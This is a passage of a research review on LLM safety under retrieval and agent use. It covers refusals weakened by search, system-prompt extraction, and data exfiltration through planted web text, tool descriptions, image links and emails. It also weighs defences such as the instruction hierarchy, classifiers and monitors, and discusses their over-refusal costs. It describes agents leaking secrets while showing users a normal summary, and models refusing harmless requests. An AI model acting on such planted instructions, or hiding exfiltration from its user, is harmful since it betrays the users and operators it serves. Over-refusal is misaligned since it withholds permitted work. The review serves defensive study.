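A user whose role-play prompt already works may not need retrieved text to get a harmful answer. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on 500 prompts that already used jailbreak techniques, including role play. Without search, the models gave harmful answers to between 56% and 87% of the prompts. Letting them search changed these rates by at most 2.2 percentage points.

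### Ordinary documents and weaker refusals

The best evidence concerns pages that nobody has tampered with. An and colleagues tested 11 models on harmful questions asked in plain words, with and without retrieved documents on the subject. Most of the models gave less safe answers when they had the documents, even though the documents came from a respectable source.

The researchers asked 5,592 harmful questions. In one condition, the model answered from its own knowledge. In another, it received the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and was told to use only those. Letting it use its own knowledge as well made almost no difference. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe.

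| Model | No documents | All five paragraphs judged safe | At least one judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. Just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a paragraph that both Llama Guard 2 and a second model judged harmful. For Llama-3-8B, the overall unsafe rate is therefore

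0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

If safe paragraphs had left the model at its original 0.3%, the same sum would have come to about 2%.

The exceptions had different causes. Zephyr had little safety training to lose. Gemma seemed safe mainly because it was bad at the task, and it refused 22.2% of harmless questions that it could have answered from Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 11 models on those harmless questions and still rarely gave an unsafe answer, so a model can be good at using documents and still refuse unsafe requests.

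An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when it had safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed information, such as by using a page on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. At other times it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that relevant documents make a topic look acceptable, and that safety training didn't cover summarising sources, but they did not test either idea. Their instructions also changed along with the documents, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

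*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when models could choose whether to search. The study tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using two sets of harmful prompts and two on social bias. On one harmful set, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of prompts without retrieval, 85% with access to Wikipedia, and 85% or 89% with web search, depending on the software. On the other, its refusals fell from 75% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 57% or 63% with web search.

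The answers became only somewhat less safe. On a five-point safety scale, GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 4.93 to between 4.73 and 4.78 on the first set, and from 4.59 to between 4.00 and 4.10 on the second. The model must therefore have given fairly mild answers to many of the requests it no longer refused.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" versions of the same models, which have had their refusals removed and don't use retrieval. The results support this mostly for bias. On the harmful prompts, only Mistral with web search scored below its uncensored version, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

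Yu, Stroebl and colleagues also varied the retrieval with Llama 3.2. A single document made the model refuse less often, and adding more made little difference. Better search results didn't make the answers less safe. The researchers suggest that retrieved text shifts the model from judging a request to summarising information, or that instructions to search and answer crowd out those about safety.

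### When the page doesn't contain the answer

Both studies leave some doubt about what counts as a safe document. A classifier may miss a harmful detail in an encyclopedia article, and the model may then repeat it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, addressed this problem by choosing the documents in advance. They used Claude to write harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, then tested five small open models on a balanced set of 346 questions. Each model answered with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles.

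All five models gave the most harmful answers when they had the article containing the answer. With articles that were merely on the topic, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4-14B was slightly less safe, though still very safe overall. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. In one case its response stated that the documents didn't contain the answer, then supplied one from the model's training.

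Answers were safest when the articles were unrelated to the request, which counts against the idea that any long text weakens refusals. But that safety was partly accidental, because many of these answers said only that the documents lacked the information, not that the request was harmful.

These results partly conflict with An's. In An's study, Llama-3-8B gave far more unsafe answers when it was given safe documents, but the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B did not in this one. The studies used different model versions, questions and judges, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Harmless documents therefore seem to make some models less safe, but this isn't a general effect of retrieval. There is much stronger evidence that models repeat a harmful answer when it is already in their context.

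### Search and research agents

Refusals learned in chat had carried over poorly to agents before researchers began to isolate the effect of retrieved documents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time with GPT-4o in chat and 74% with a browser agent built on it, even without a jailbreak.

The four models in Zhan and colleagues' tests varied more. On 313 plainly harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it became a search agent. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.3%, but Qwen-2.5-14B's fell slightly, from 8.8% to 7.9%. Training Qwen-2.5-7B only to find correct answers raised its rate further, to 36.3%. When the training also rewarded safe searches and safe answers, the rate was 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on the main question-answering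 test. Learning to search therefore does not have to weaken a model's refusals.

Zhan's agents gave the fewest harmful answers to plain requests when they didn't search, and the most when at least one search query was itself unsafe. *COMPASS* (2026) reports the same pattern. This is partly expected because an agent that refuses at once has no reason to search. Zhan and colleagues ran a more informative test of the documents themselves by removing those judged unsafe. The accuracy-trained Qwen-2.5-7B agent's rate of harmful answers fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%.

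In tests, the problem persists in some newer and larger systems but not in all. For *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields, from chemistry to law. They tested ordinary models and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The table compares five of these agents with their underlying models or, in Gemini's case, with the model Li and colleagues used for comparison.

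| Model | Refused on its own | Research agent | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | o3 Deep Research | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 73.2% | DeerFlow | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | WebThinker | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.9% | WebThinker | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | Gemini Deep Research | 63.1% |

A refusal rate doesn't show how harmful the remaining answers are. GPT-5.4 on its own refused 18.8% of the hazardous questions, but its answers had the lowest average harm score of any ordinary model. Li and colleagues combine refusals and harmfulness in a single score, which was 32.3% higher on average for agents than for ordinary models. That figure may be unreliable, because some published scores are higher than the formula allows. The formula multiplies the question's severity, which is at most 5, by one-eighth of the sum of two ratings of the answer. With o3's average ratings,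 the score for the questions it answered could be at most 5 × (3.234 + 2.054) / 8 ≈ 3.31, but the paper gives 3.372.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also found large differences between agents. It counted a harmful request as successful if any of three attempts worked. With GPT-5.2, the success rate was 70 percentage points higher in an agent called DrugAgent than in the model alone, and 18 points higher in ChemToolAgent. A third agent, STELLA, showed no change, even though its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 14 points higher than its underlying model's.

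These comparisons change the instructions, tools and planning as well as the retrieved text. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) notes that it is unclear which parts of an agent's input weaken its refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues had already found that tools alone can reduce refusals, so the drop in o3's refusals can't confidently be attributed to web pages.

For ordinary questions, search seems to make little difference. Ceron and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from real conversations. The models gave information that could directly help someone cause harm in 4.7% of answers without search and 4.4% with it. But few of these users were trying to get forbidden content, and the researchers ran significance tests only for improvements, so they couldn't have confirmed that search made a model worse.

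### Does the model add anything to a search engine?

One reply to these findings is that a model which repeats a harmful page gives the user nothing he couldn't have found with a search engine. This is somewhat persuasive when the page contains the whole answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser make a similar argument for publishing their benchmark, since its harmful answers all come from Wikipedia. The argument also applies when the user supplies a document containing the answer, because he already has it.

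The reply is weaker when the model adds something of its own. In An's examples, the speech promoting climate change denial was not on the page about countering it, and the model added details from its own knowledge that were not in any of the documents. A model can also combine facts that are easy to find separately but hard to put together.

Li and colleagues tried to measure this added value. Their software extracts up to ten technical claims from an answer and searches the web and specialist databases for each. A language model then rates how easy each claim is to find and how hard it would be to combine the sources. The resulting "net-new risk" rating, from 1 to 4, agreed fairly well with the ratings of doctoral students, who spent an average of almost an hour and a half on each answer.

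The research agents scored between 1.2 and 2.0 on average, so a typical answer added little to public knowledge, but a few answers may still have added a great deal. Gemini Deep Research averaged 2.03, compared with 1.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. o3 Deep Research averaged slightly less than o3, but it answered 55% of the hazardous questions, compared with 18% for o3. Three times as many answers can help more people, even if each answer contains no more new information.

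The comparison with a search engine also holds only if the user wanted the harmful text and could judge it. Someone who asks about a treatment may not know that the answer repeats a seller's false claim. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when it had searched the web. A chatbot can therefore make a false claim more persuasive even if it adds nothing to what the page said.

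## Can a web page make a model reveal its system prompt?

A web page can contain a request for the system prompt, and a model that reads the page may comply, but the attacker gains nothing unless the answer reaches him. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Many have extracted system prompts by chatting with a model, and several have used planted text to make agents send out other private data. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an ordinary web page makes an agent send its system prompt to an attacker.

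### What system prompts contain

System prompts usually contain the model's role, its safety policies, the format of its answers and limits on its use of tools, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). Some operators also include business knowledge. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) invented a typical case for a security test, a cycling coach app whose confidential prompt contains expert advice. A competitor who obtained the prompt could copy the advice.

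Some information should not be in a system prompt at all. OWASP, a non-profit group, publishes lists of common software security risks, including one for language models. An entry in that list, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, warns that prompts may contain access keys, database passwords or details of who has which permissions. They may also contain internal rules, such as a bank's limit of 5,000 dollars a day on a customer's transactions.

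Many people want to read these prompts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub contain prompts that outsiders extracted from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including their instructions for using tools. More than 137,000 GitHub users have starred the collections.

### A user can read the answer

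Someone who types a request for the system prompt sees the model's reply on the screen. Perez and Ribeiro tested this kind of extraction in 2022, and most research since then has used the same approach.

In the broadest test, Serpa and her co-authors gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code, with an order never to reveal it, even in a poem, a riddle or a game. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 82%.

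That figure is the share of models that revealed the code at least once over any number of attempts, so it doesn't show how often a single request works. Of the other 67 models, the researchers had discarded 17 and still had 50 in the queue, so these models did not necessarily resist. The code also had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a real password. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 14,904 custom GPTs that found a similar result for prompts as a whole, with 92.2% vulnerable to extraction.

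A user can also check whether the system prompt a model gives him is genuine, since the model may invent one or mix real instructions with plausible additions. *Just Ask* (2026) describes a coding agent that extracts system prompts through conversation and treats consistency between answers as a sign that the text is genuine. The researchers also compared one extracted prompt with text recovered from a published software package and found the same instructions in different wording.

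Someone who plants a request in a web page can compare answers only if several come back to him.

An attacker usually doesn't need a web page to get a system prompt. Operators tend to give every user of a product much the same one, so anyone who can open an account can extract it from their own chat. A page is useful mainly against an assistant the attacker can't use directly, such as a company's internal one. This may partly explain why Khodayari and colleagues found only nine requests for system prompts in their search of the web.

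### How the answer could get back

Even if a model follows a request planted in a web page, its answer needs a way to reach whoever planted the request. The available routes depend on what the operator has connected to the model.

The most direct way to send private text out is through a web request. An agent that can open web addresses can put the text in an address on the attacker's server, which records every address requested. *Takedown* (2025) examined the web-fetching tools of several coding agents and found one that made web requests without asking the user. By default, that agent's context also held information about the user's system and the contents of open files.

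If the model's answer includes an image stored elsewhere, the chat window may request it automatically, and the image's address can carry data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) lists a 2023 demonstration of this and later ones that used an email to a workplace assistant and a research agent's browsing. An ordinary link is less reliable because the user has to click on it. Serpa and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant present a link that carried data from the victim's private channels.

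An agent can also leak data through a message or post it writes. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) simulates an attack in which planted text gets a banking assistant to email a customer's personal data to the attacker. A post also works if the attacker can read it. Serpa and colleagues also cite a 2025 demonstration in which a developer asked an assistant to review the open issues in a GitHub project. One issue contained planted instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private projects.

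If a bot replies in public, the attacker can read any leaked system prompt in its reply. But an attacker who can also talk to the bot could have asked it for the prompt directly.

An assistant with none of these channels can reveal its system prompt only to its user. Suppose a library's chatbot reads a book review that contains a request for its system prompt, and then recites the prompt in its summary. The user sees instructions about opening hours and forbidden topics, but the person who wrote the review doesn't see them or find out that the chatbot complied.

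The amount of text the channel can carry also matters. Most of the tests below involved sending a short secret, such as a code or a token. A system prompt can be thousands of words long, which would fit in an email but not easily in a single web address.

### Tests that come close

Bazinska and colleagues' benchmark, b3, covers both routes, but not for system prompts. It has ten scenarios, each at three levels of defence. The attacker types into a chat box in four of them and plants text in something the model reads in the other six. The researchers turned the scenarios into an online game, in which 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks, and 10,935 of these succeeded. They then ran 210 of the best attacks against 34 models.

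None of the ten scenarios uses planted text to extract a system prompt. Two of the chat scenarios involve extraction, one of the cycling coach's system prompt and the other of a shopping assistant's list of tools. Two of the scenarios with planted text also involve leaks, but of a user's chat history and confidential details about a witness.

For the cycling coach, the score depends on *r*, the share of the prompt's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order:

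score = max(*r* − 0.1, 0) / 0.9

The subtraction corrects for words that any two texts share. Players needed a score above 0.75 to advance, so they had to recover about 78% of the prompt in its original order. A model could reveal the full substance of its prompt by paraphrasing every rule and still score low.

The paper charts its results by type of task, but it groups the system prompt with the tool list and gives no separate figure for either in the text. It reports that the best and worst models differed from one type of task to another, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how likely it is to reveal its system prompt.

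*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer numbers on data leaking through a tool. The researchers built an agent that could search the web and a company's knowledge base. The user asked it to summarize a blog post that contained hidden instructions in white text on a white background. An attack succeeded if the agent looked up a secret about a company project and used the search tool to send it to the researchers' server.

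They tried 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models, using 89 templates in 12 versions each. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Attacks that got the secret out |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano, gpt-oss-120b and three others | 0.0% |

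Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, but model size did not explain the differences. Rall and colleagues attribute OpenAI's low rates to its training in an instruction hierarchy, though their experiment could not test that. A model that does badly on this test may still do well on others. Grok 4 did far worse than any other model here, yet its overall vulnerability score in b3 was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than most.

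Success rates also varied between attacks. The mean rate across all 28 models is 7.5%, but that includes altered versions of the templates, some in encodings that the models couldn't read. In their original wording, the templates succeeded more than 12% of the time. The twenty most effective templates included role-play prompts and jailbreaks that had been public since at least 2023, and a role-play template was among those that best survived rewording. The study did not compare the same request with and without a character, so it can't show how much the role play contributed.

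These rates don't carry over directly to system prompts. The secret was in a knowledge base, so the agent had to look it up before sending it. A system prompt is already in the model's context, so the agent wouldn't need that step. But developers train some models to refuse requests for their system prompts. The researchers also sent the agent straight to the malicious page, so the results don't account for the difficulty of getting a page retrieved.

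Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, removed the lookup by putting sensitive data directly in the model's context. In 480 runs with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a malicious page made the agent send the data out about 89% of the time. The user usually saw a normal summary, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Lan and colleagues list system instructions among the things an agent should keep private, but the system prompt in their experiment contained only the format for tool calls, which wasn't worth stealing.

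In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a case closer to that of a guarded prompt. They gave their agent a secret token and told it not to disclose it, and the attacker controlled only the page that the user wanted summarised. They counted a leak if the agent sent the token to an outside address or showed it in the reply, although the attacker would receive the token only in the first case.

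GPT-4o leaked the token in none of 200 trials when the attacks were openly worded, but in 40% of trials when the attacks disguised the demand as a routine part of the task. The order to keep the token secret seems to have had little effect. In a separate run, the leak rate for disguised attacks was 31.9% with the order and 38.1% without it. That difference is smaller than the one between two runs of the identical test (31.9% and 40.0%).

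The same approach didn't make the ChatGPT product leak the token in any of 48 valid trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Rahman and Kim don't know what stopped the attacks, since OpenAI can add protections around the model that outsiders can't see. Results for a bare model may therefore overstate the risk to people who use the finished product.

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) reports a 92.2% success rate for indirect prompt injection against custom GPTs. An attack counted as successful if the GPT used a tool to break a policy in at least one of three tries, for example by generating restricted content or revealing where system files were stored. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often GPTs disclosed their system prompts. It is easy to confuse with the prompt extraction rate in the survey that Serpa and colleagues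 cite, which is also 92.2%.

### Extraction through a malicious tool

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement of system prompts leaking through a tool. It covers six real coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The attacker runs an outside tool that someone has connected to the agent, and writes the description the model reads to learn what information the tool needs.

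A model that would refuse to recite its system prompt in a chat may still copy it into the information it sends to a tool. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model treats this as filling in a form rather than answering a request for disclosure. Their method recovered more of the prompt than the alternatives did in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. Every agent tested with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4 leaked something.

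This attacker has much more control than someone who writes a web page. Whatever the model sends to the tool goes straight to him, so he already has a return channel. Xie and colleagues also assume that he extracts the prompt from his own copy of the coding agent. He can do this without involving a victim, then use the prompt against other users of the same product.

### Does a leaked prompt matter?

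OWASP lists leaked system prompts among its ten main risks for language-model applications, yet it also advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". It argues that the real risk comes from what operators put in the prompt or expect it to do, rather than from the disclosure itself. If a prompt contains a database password, the mistake was putting it there. If a bank's transaction limit exists only as a sentence in the prompt, a customer might persuade the model to ignore it without ever seeing it. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the product and watching what it refuses.

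Some developers publish their prompts. xAI had already published Grok's instructions by the time of the "MechaHitler" episode in July 2025, so outsiders could see what the company changed in response. Publishing a prompt leaves no secret to extract and lets users check what the operator has told the model to do. Publishing is easier for the developer of a general chatbot than for a company whose prompt contains expert knowledge it sells.

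The counterargument is that a system prompt can help an attacker even if it contains no passwords. It may list the agent's tools, how to call them, and when the agent asks for permission. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an attacker extracts the rules first and then writes an injection to get around them.

Xie and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind. They used the extracted prompts to tailor a second attack to each coding agent, and got every combination of agent and model they tested to run commands of their choice. The second attack also did better than existing ones, but it used a different method as well as the leaked prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts helped.

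Leaked prompts therefore probably save attackers some guesswork, especially with agents that have powerful tools. For the popular coding agents, much of that information is already in the public collections. A leak from an internal company agent could reveal more, because outsiders can't question the agent and its prompt may describe systems unknown outside the company.

An attacker with a working channel for sending data out can usually find something more valuable to take than the system prompt. The Slack and GitHub demonstrations were both aimed at private data, as were most of the experiments with planted text. An operator who worries only about the system prompt may overlook the emails, files and customer records that could be stolen the same way.

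## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Developers can defend against a planted jailbreak at several points. They can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, use a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to check what the model reads or writes, or limit what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. *AgentSys* (2026) similarly groups defences against indirect prompt injection into robust models, detectors and system-level controls. All of them have drawbacks, such as refused requests, lost pages, slower answers or unfinished tasks.

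### Training the model to ignore what it reads

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models follow injected instructions because they give a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. To fix this, they trained the model to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then tool output.

Lower-ranking instructions are often harmless. A user who asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish isn't contradicting the dealer. The researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. When instructions conflicted with a higher level, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them.

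Wallace and colleagues treat web pages more strictly. In this version of the hierarchy, the model should ignore every instruction on a website. To train it, they took examples of a model browsing the web and trained a second model to add injections to the search results, rewarding it whenever it misled the first. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the injections.

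"The Instruction Hierarchy" compares GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on hierarchy examples with a copy trained without them. The largest gain was in resistance to system-prompt extraction, which improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreak examples, and the model also became better at ignoring injections from tools other than the browser. Explaining the hierarchy in a system prompt instead of training on it helped much less.

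The drawback was over-refusal, which means refusing or ignoring harmless requests. Most of the over-refusal tests showed little change, but the trained model did worse on two. One consisted of innocent questions about the system prompt, and the other of harmless requests that used the wording of well-known jailbreaks. The second result suggests that the model had partly learned to react to the wording of a jailbreak instead of the content of the request.

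OpenAI's later work states the rule more exactly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

In words, the model follows a lower role's instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher one, and otherwise ignores it.

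Read literally, this formula gives tool output the least authority, but still some. If a weather page tells its reader to use a pirate accent, that conflicts with nothing in a typical system prompt or a request for a summary, so the formula would allow it. Guo and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they call tool messages untrusted. The stricter 2024 rule, a blanket ban, avoids this problem, but agents sometimes need to follow a page's directions. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a harmless instruction to click a link for a basketball score, and they list the ban among the things to refine.

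Guo and colleagues trained the model on simple rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi". An attacking model wrote messages that conflicted with the rule and revised them by testing them on the current version of the model being trained. Some tasks penalised needless refusals. In one, the system prompt contains a password labelled as not confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

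Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its resistance to OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. Although there was less room for improvement, the training removed just a quarter of the remaining failures, so a perfect internal score is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe answers to users fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

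The training also made the model more resistant to human attackers. OpenAI hired 127 workers to attack the models and revise their attempts. The workers shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite averaging more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). The tasks were of the same simple kind as in training and did not involve web pages, so the result shows resistance to persistent attackers in general.

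The trained model kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the tasks that penalised refusals raised measured robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who reports only robustness can therefore improve that score by making the model refuse more.

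*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious.

Adding levels to the instruction hierarchy won't help if a model trusts tools too much, because a ranking of commands doesn't determine which facts the model should accept. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested placing untrusted text in a made-up tool result, where a model trained on the hierarchy should give it the least weight. Some models did the opposite. The paper speculates that search results and calculations in training data are usually correct, so models learn to believe them. Grok 4 made a related mistake when it took its surname from a search result.

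### Scanning what the model reads

A classifier on tool output gives each result a risk score, and the application rejects the result if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) uses one such detector as a baseline. The paper uses AgentDojo, a common benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging.

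Some of the best evidence for checks around a model comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It tested its browser extension against an attacker that adapted its text over 100 attempts per environment. The rates below are shares of the attacks that each model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
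| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards achieved little, but the improved ones made more difference than the choice of model. Haiku with the improved safeguards did better than Opus without them. Anthropic ran this test on its own product. It tested the safeguards together, so the results don't show how much scanning the incoming text contributed.

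Detectors can miss attacks written to evade them and raise false alarms on harmless text that looks malicious, according to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). A detector looking for persona prompts can make both errors. It may miss a persona written as a plain description without any command, and it may flag a theatre blog or game manual full of sentences that assign someone a character.

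A detector's average accuracy also may not show where it is weakest. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, PIShield was worse at recognising the injections that succeeded, which operators most need to catch.

### A page about jailbreaks and a page that contains one

Any filter for attack text has to distinguish pages that contain a real jailbreak from pages that only quote one. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 phrase matches in Common Crawl, but only 12,075 (43%) were real injections. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 714 had no real injections.

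The 43% figure is too high for an assistant that reads pages as text, because at least 5,408 of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, which such an assistant never sees. Without those, 6,667 of the remaining 22,452 matches were real injections, or about 30%.

The human reviewers could also read up to 1,000 characters of context and look for signs of concealment, such as tiny type. A classifier that receives plain text can't detect these signs, and it may get only part of the page, without the heading that identifies the passage as an example.

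Rarity makes the problem much worse. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one page in 124,000 is hostile, as in the Common Crawl sample, then

false alarms per true alarm = (123,999 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.99) ≈ 1,250

To raise only one false alarm for each true one, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless page in 125,000. The phrase search came close to that rate. It matched 10,674 pages without a real injection out of 1.2 billion, or roughly one in 112,000, and more than half of its matches were still false alarms.

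The same classifier is far more useful where attacks are common. If one message in 100 is hostile, as might happen in a targeted mailbox, half of its alarms are false. An operator therefore needs to know what the assistant reads in order to judge a detector.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the application responds. If it discards every flagged page, an assistant that reads 100 pages a day loses about one harmless page daily, and a user who researches computer security loses many more. If the alarm only triggers a closer check, the user may notice only a delay. *CausalArmor* (2026) takes the second approach, cleaning untrusted text only when that text, rather than the user's request, seems to be driving the agent's next action. The paper claims to match the security of stricter defences while keeping the agent about as fast and useful as one with no defence.

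If assistants discard pages that contain familiar attack phrases, anyone who can comment on a page could block assistants from reading it by posting such a phrase there. Some site owners would welcome this as a way to keep scrapers out, but a shop could also use it to hide a rival's page from assistants.

It is better for the model to finish the user's task, ignore the planted instruction and tell the user about it. If the page is about sourdough, the model should summarise the recipe and mention that the page contains text aimed at AI systems. If the page is a tutorial about jailbreaks, the model should explain the examples without acting on them. It doesn't need to work out what the writer intended, because it should ignore the instruction in either case, and a mistaken warning adds only one unnecessary sentence.

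The training that Wallace and colleagues describe solves only part of the problem. A model trained to answer as if it had never seen an injection won't tell the user that a seller's website tries to steer AI assistants. A model that does warn the user may still have followed the injection.

### Scanning what the model writes

An output classifier checks the model's answer for forbidden text. Such text looks much the same whether the jailbreak came from a user, a web page or an uploaded document, so the classifier doesn't need to find the source. It also doesn't need to recognise personas, because it flags role-play only when the answer contains forbidden text. Bing Chat's deletion of half-written answers in 2023 was an early example of this defence.

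Guo and colleagues tested a related check, an output monitor. A second copy of the model reads the conversation and the reply, then rates from 1 to 5 whether the reply followed the instruction hierarchy. With the monitor added to the trained GPT-5-Mini, the human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of 265 tasks to 7.1% of 268. That drop is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The experiment counted every flagged reply as a failed attack, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored perfectly, and judging the result requires a false-alarm rate as well.

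When the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error, the monitor kept the attacker's success rate lower on all three types of task they tried. But against fixed attacks, adding safeguards to the trained model brought only small gains in robustness and larger losses in ability, and some safeguards reduced both. The same safeguards had helped the original model more.

The main weakness of checking answers is that an agent can do harm without writing anything suspicious. It can send a private file to a stranger and then give the user a normal summary, as happened in Lan and colleagues' experiments. False advice is also hard to catch, because a worthless remedy can sound like ordinary health information.

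To prevent harmful actions, a classifier has to check tool calls before they run. Anthropic added such a classifier to Claude Opus 5.5 for coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Judging actions is harder than detecting forbidden text, because the same action, such as deleting a folder, can be fine if the user asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page.

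Output checks also cause over-blocking, and developers have to choose how much to accept. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in its cybersecurity safeguards while the company works to reduce false alarms. The system sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, so a researcher with a legitimate task still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

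Narrower rules can also reduce interruptions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on an earlier system card, notes that the misuse classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the Opus 5 classifiers allow source code analysis but block searches for weaknesses in compiled programs. A lower trigger rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, though, because a classifier that misses more misuse also triggers less often.

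Training has a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones.

### Limiting what the model can do

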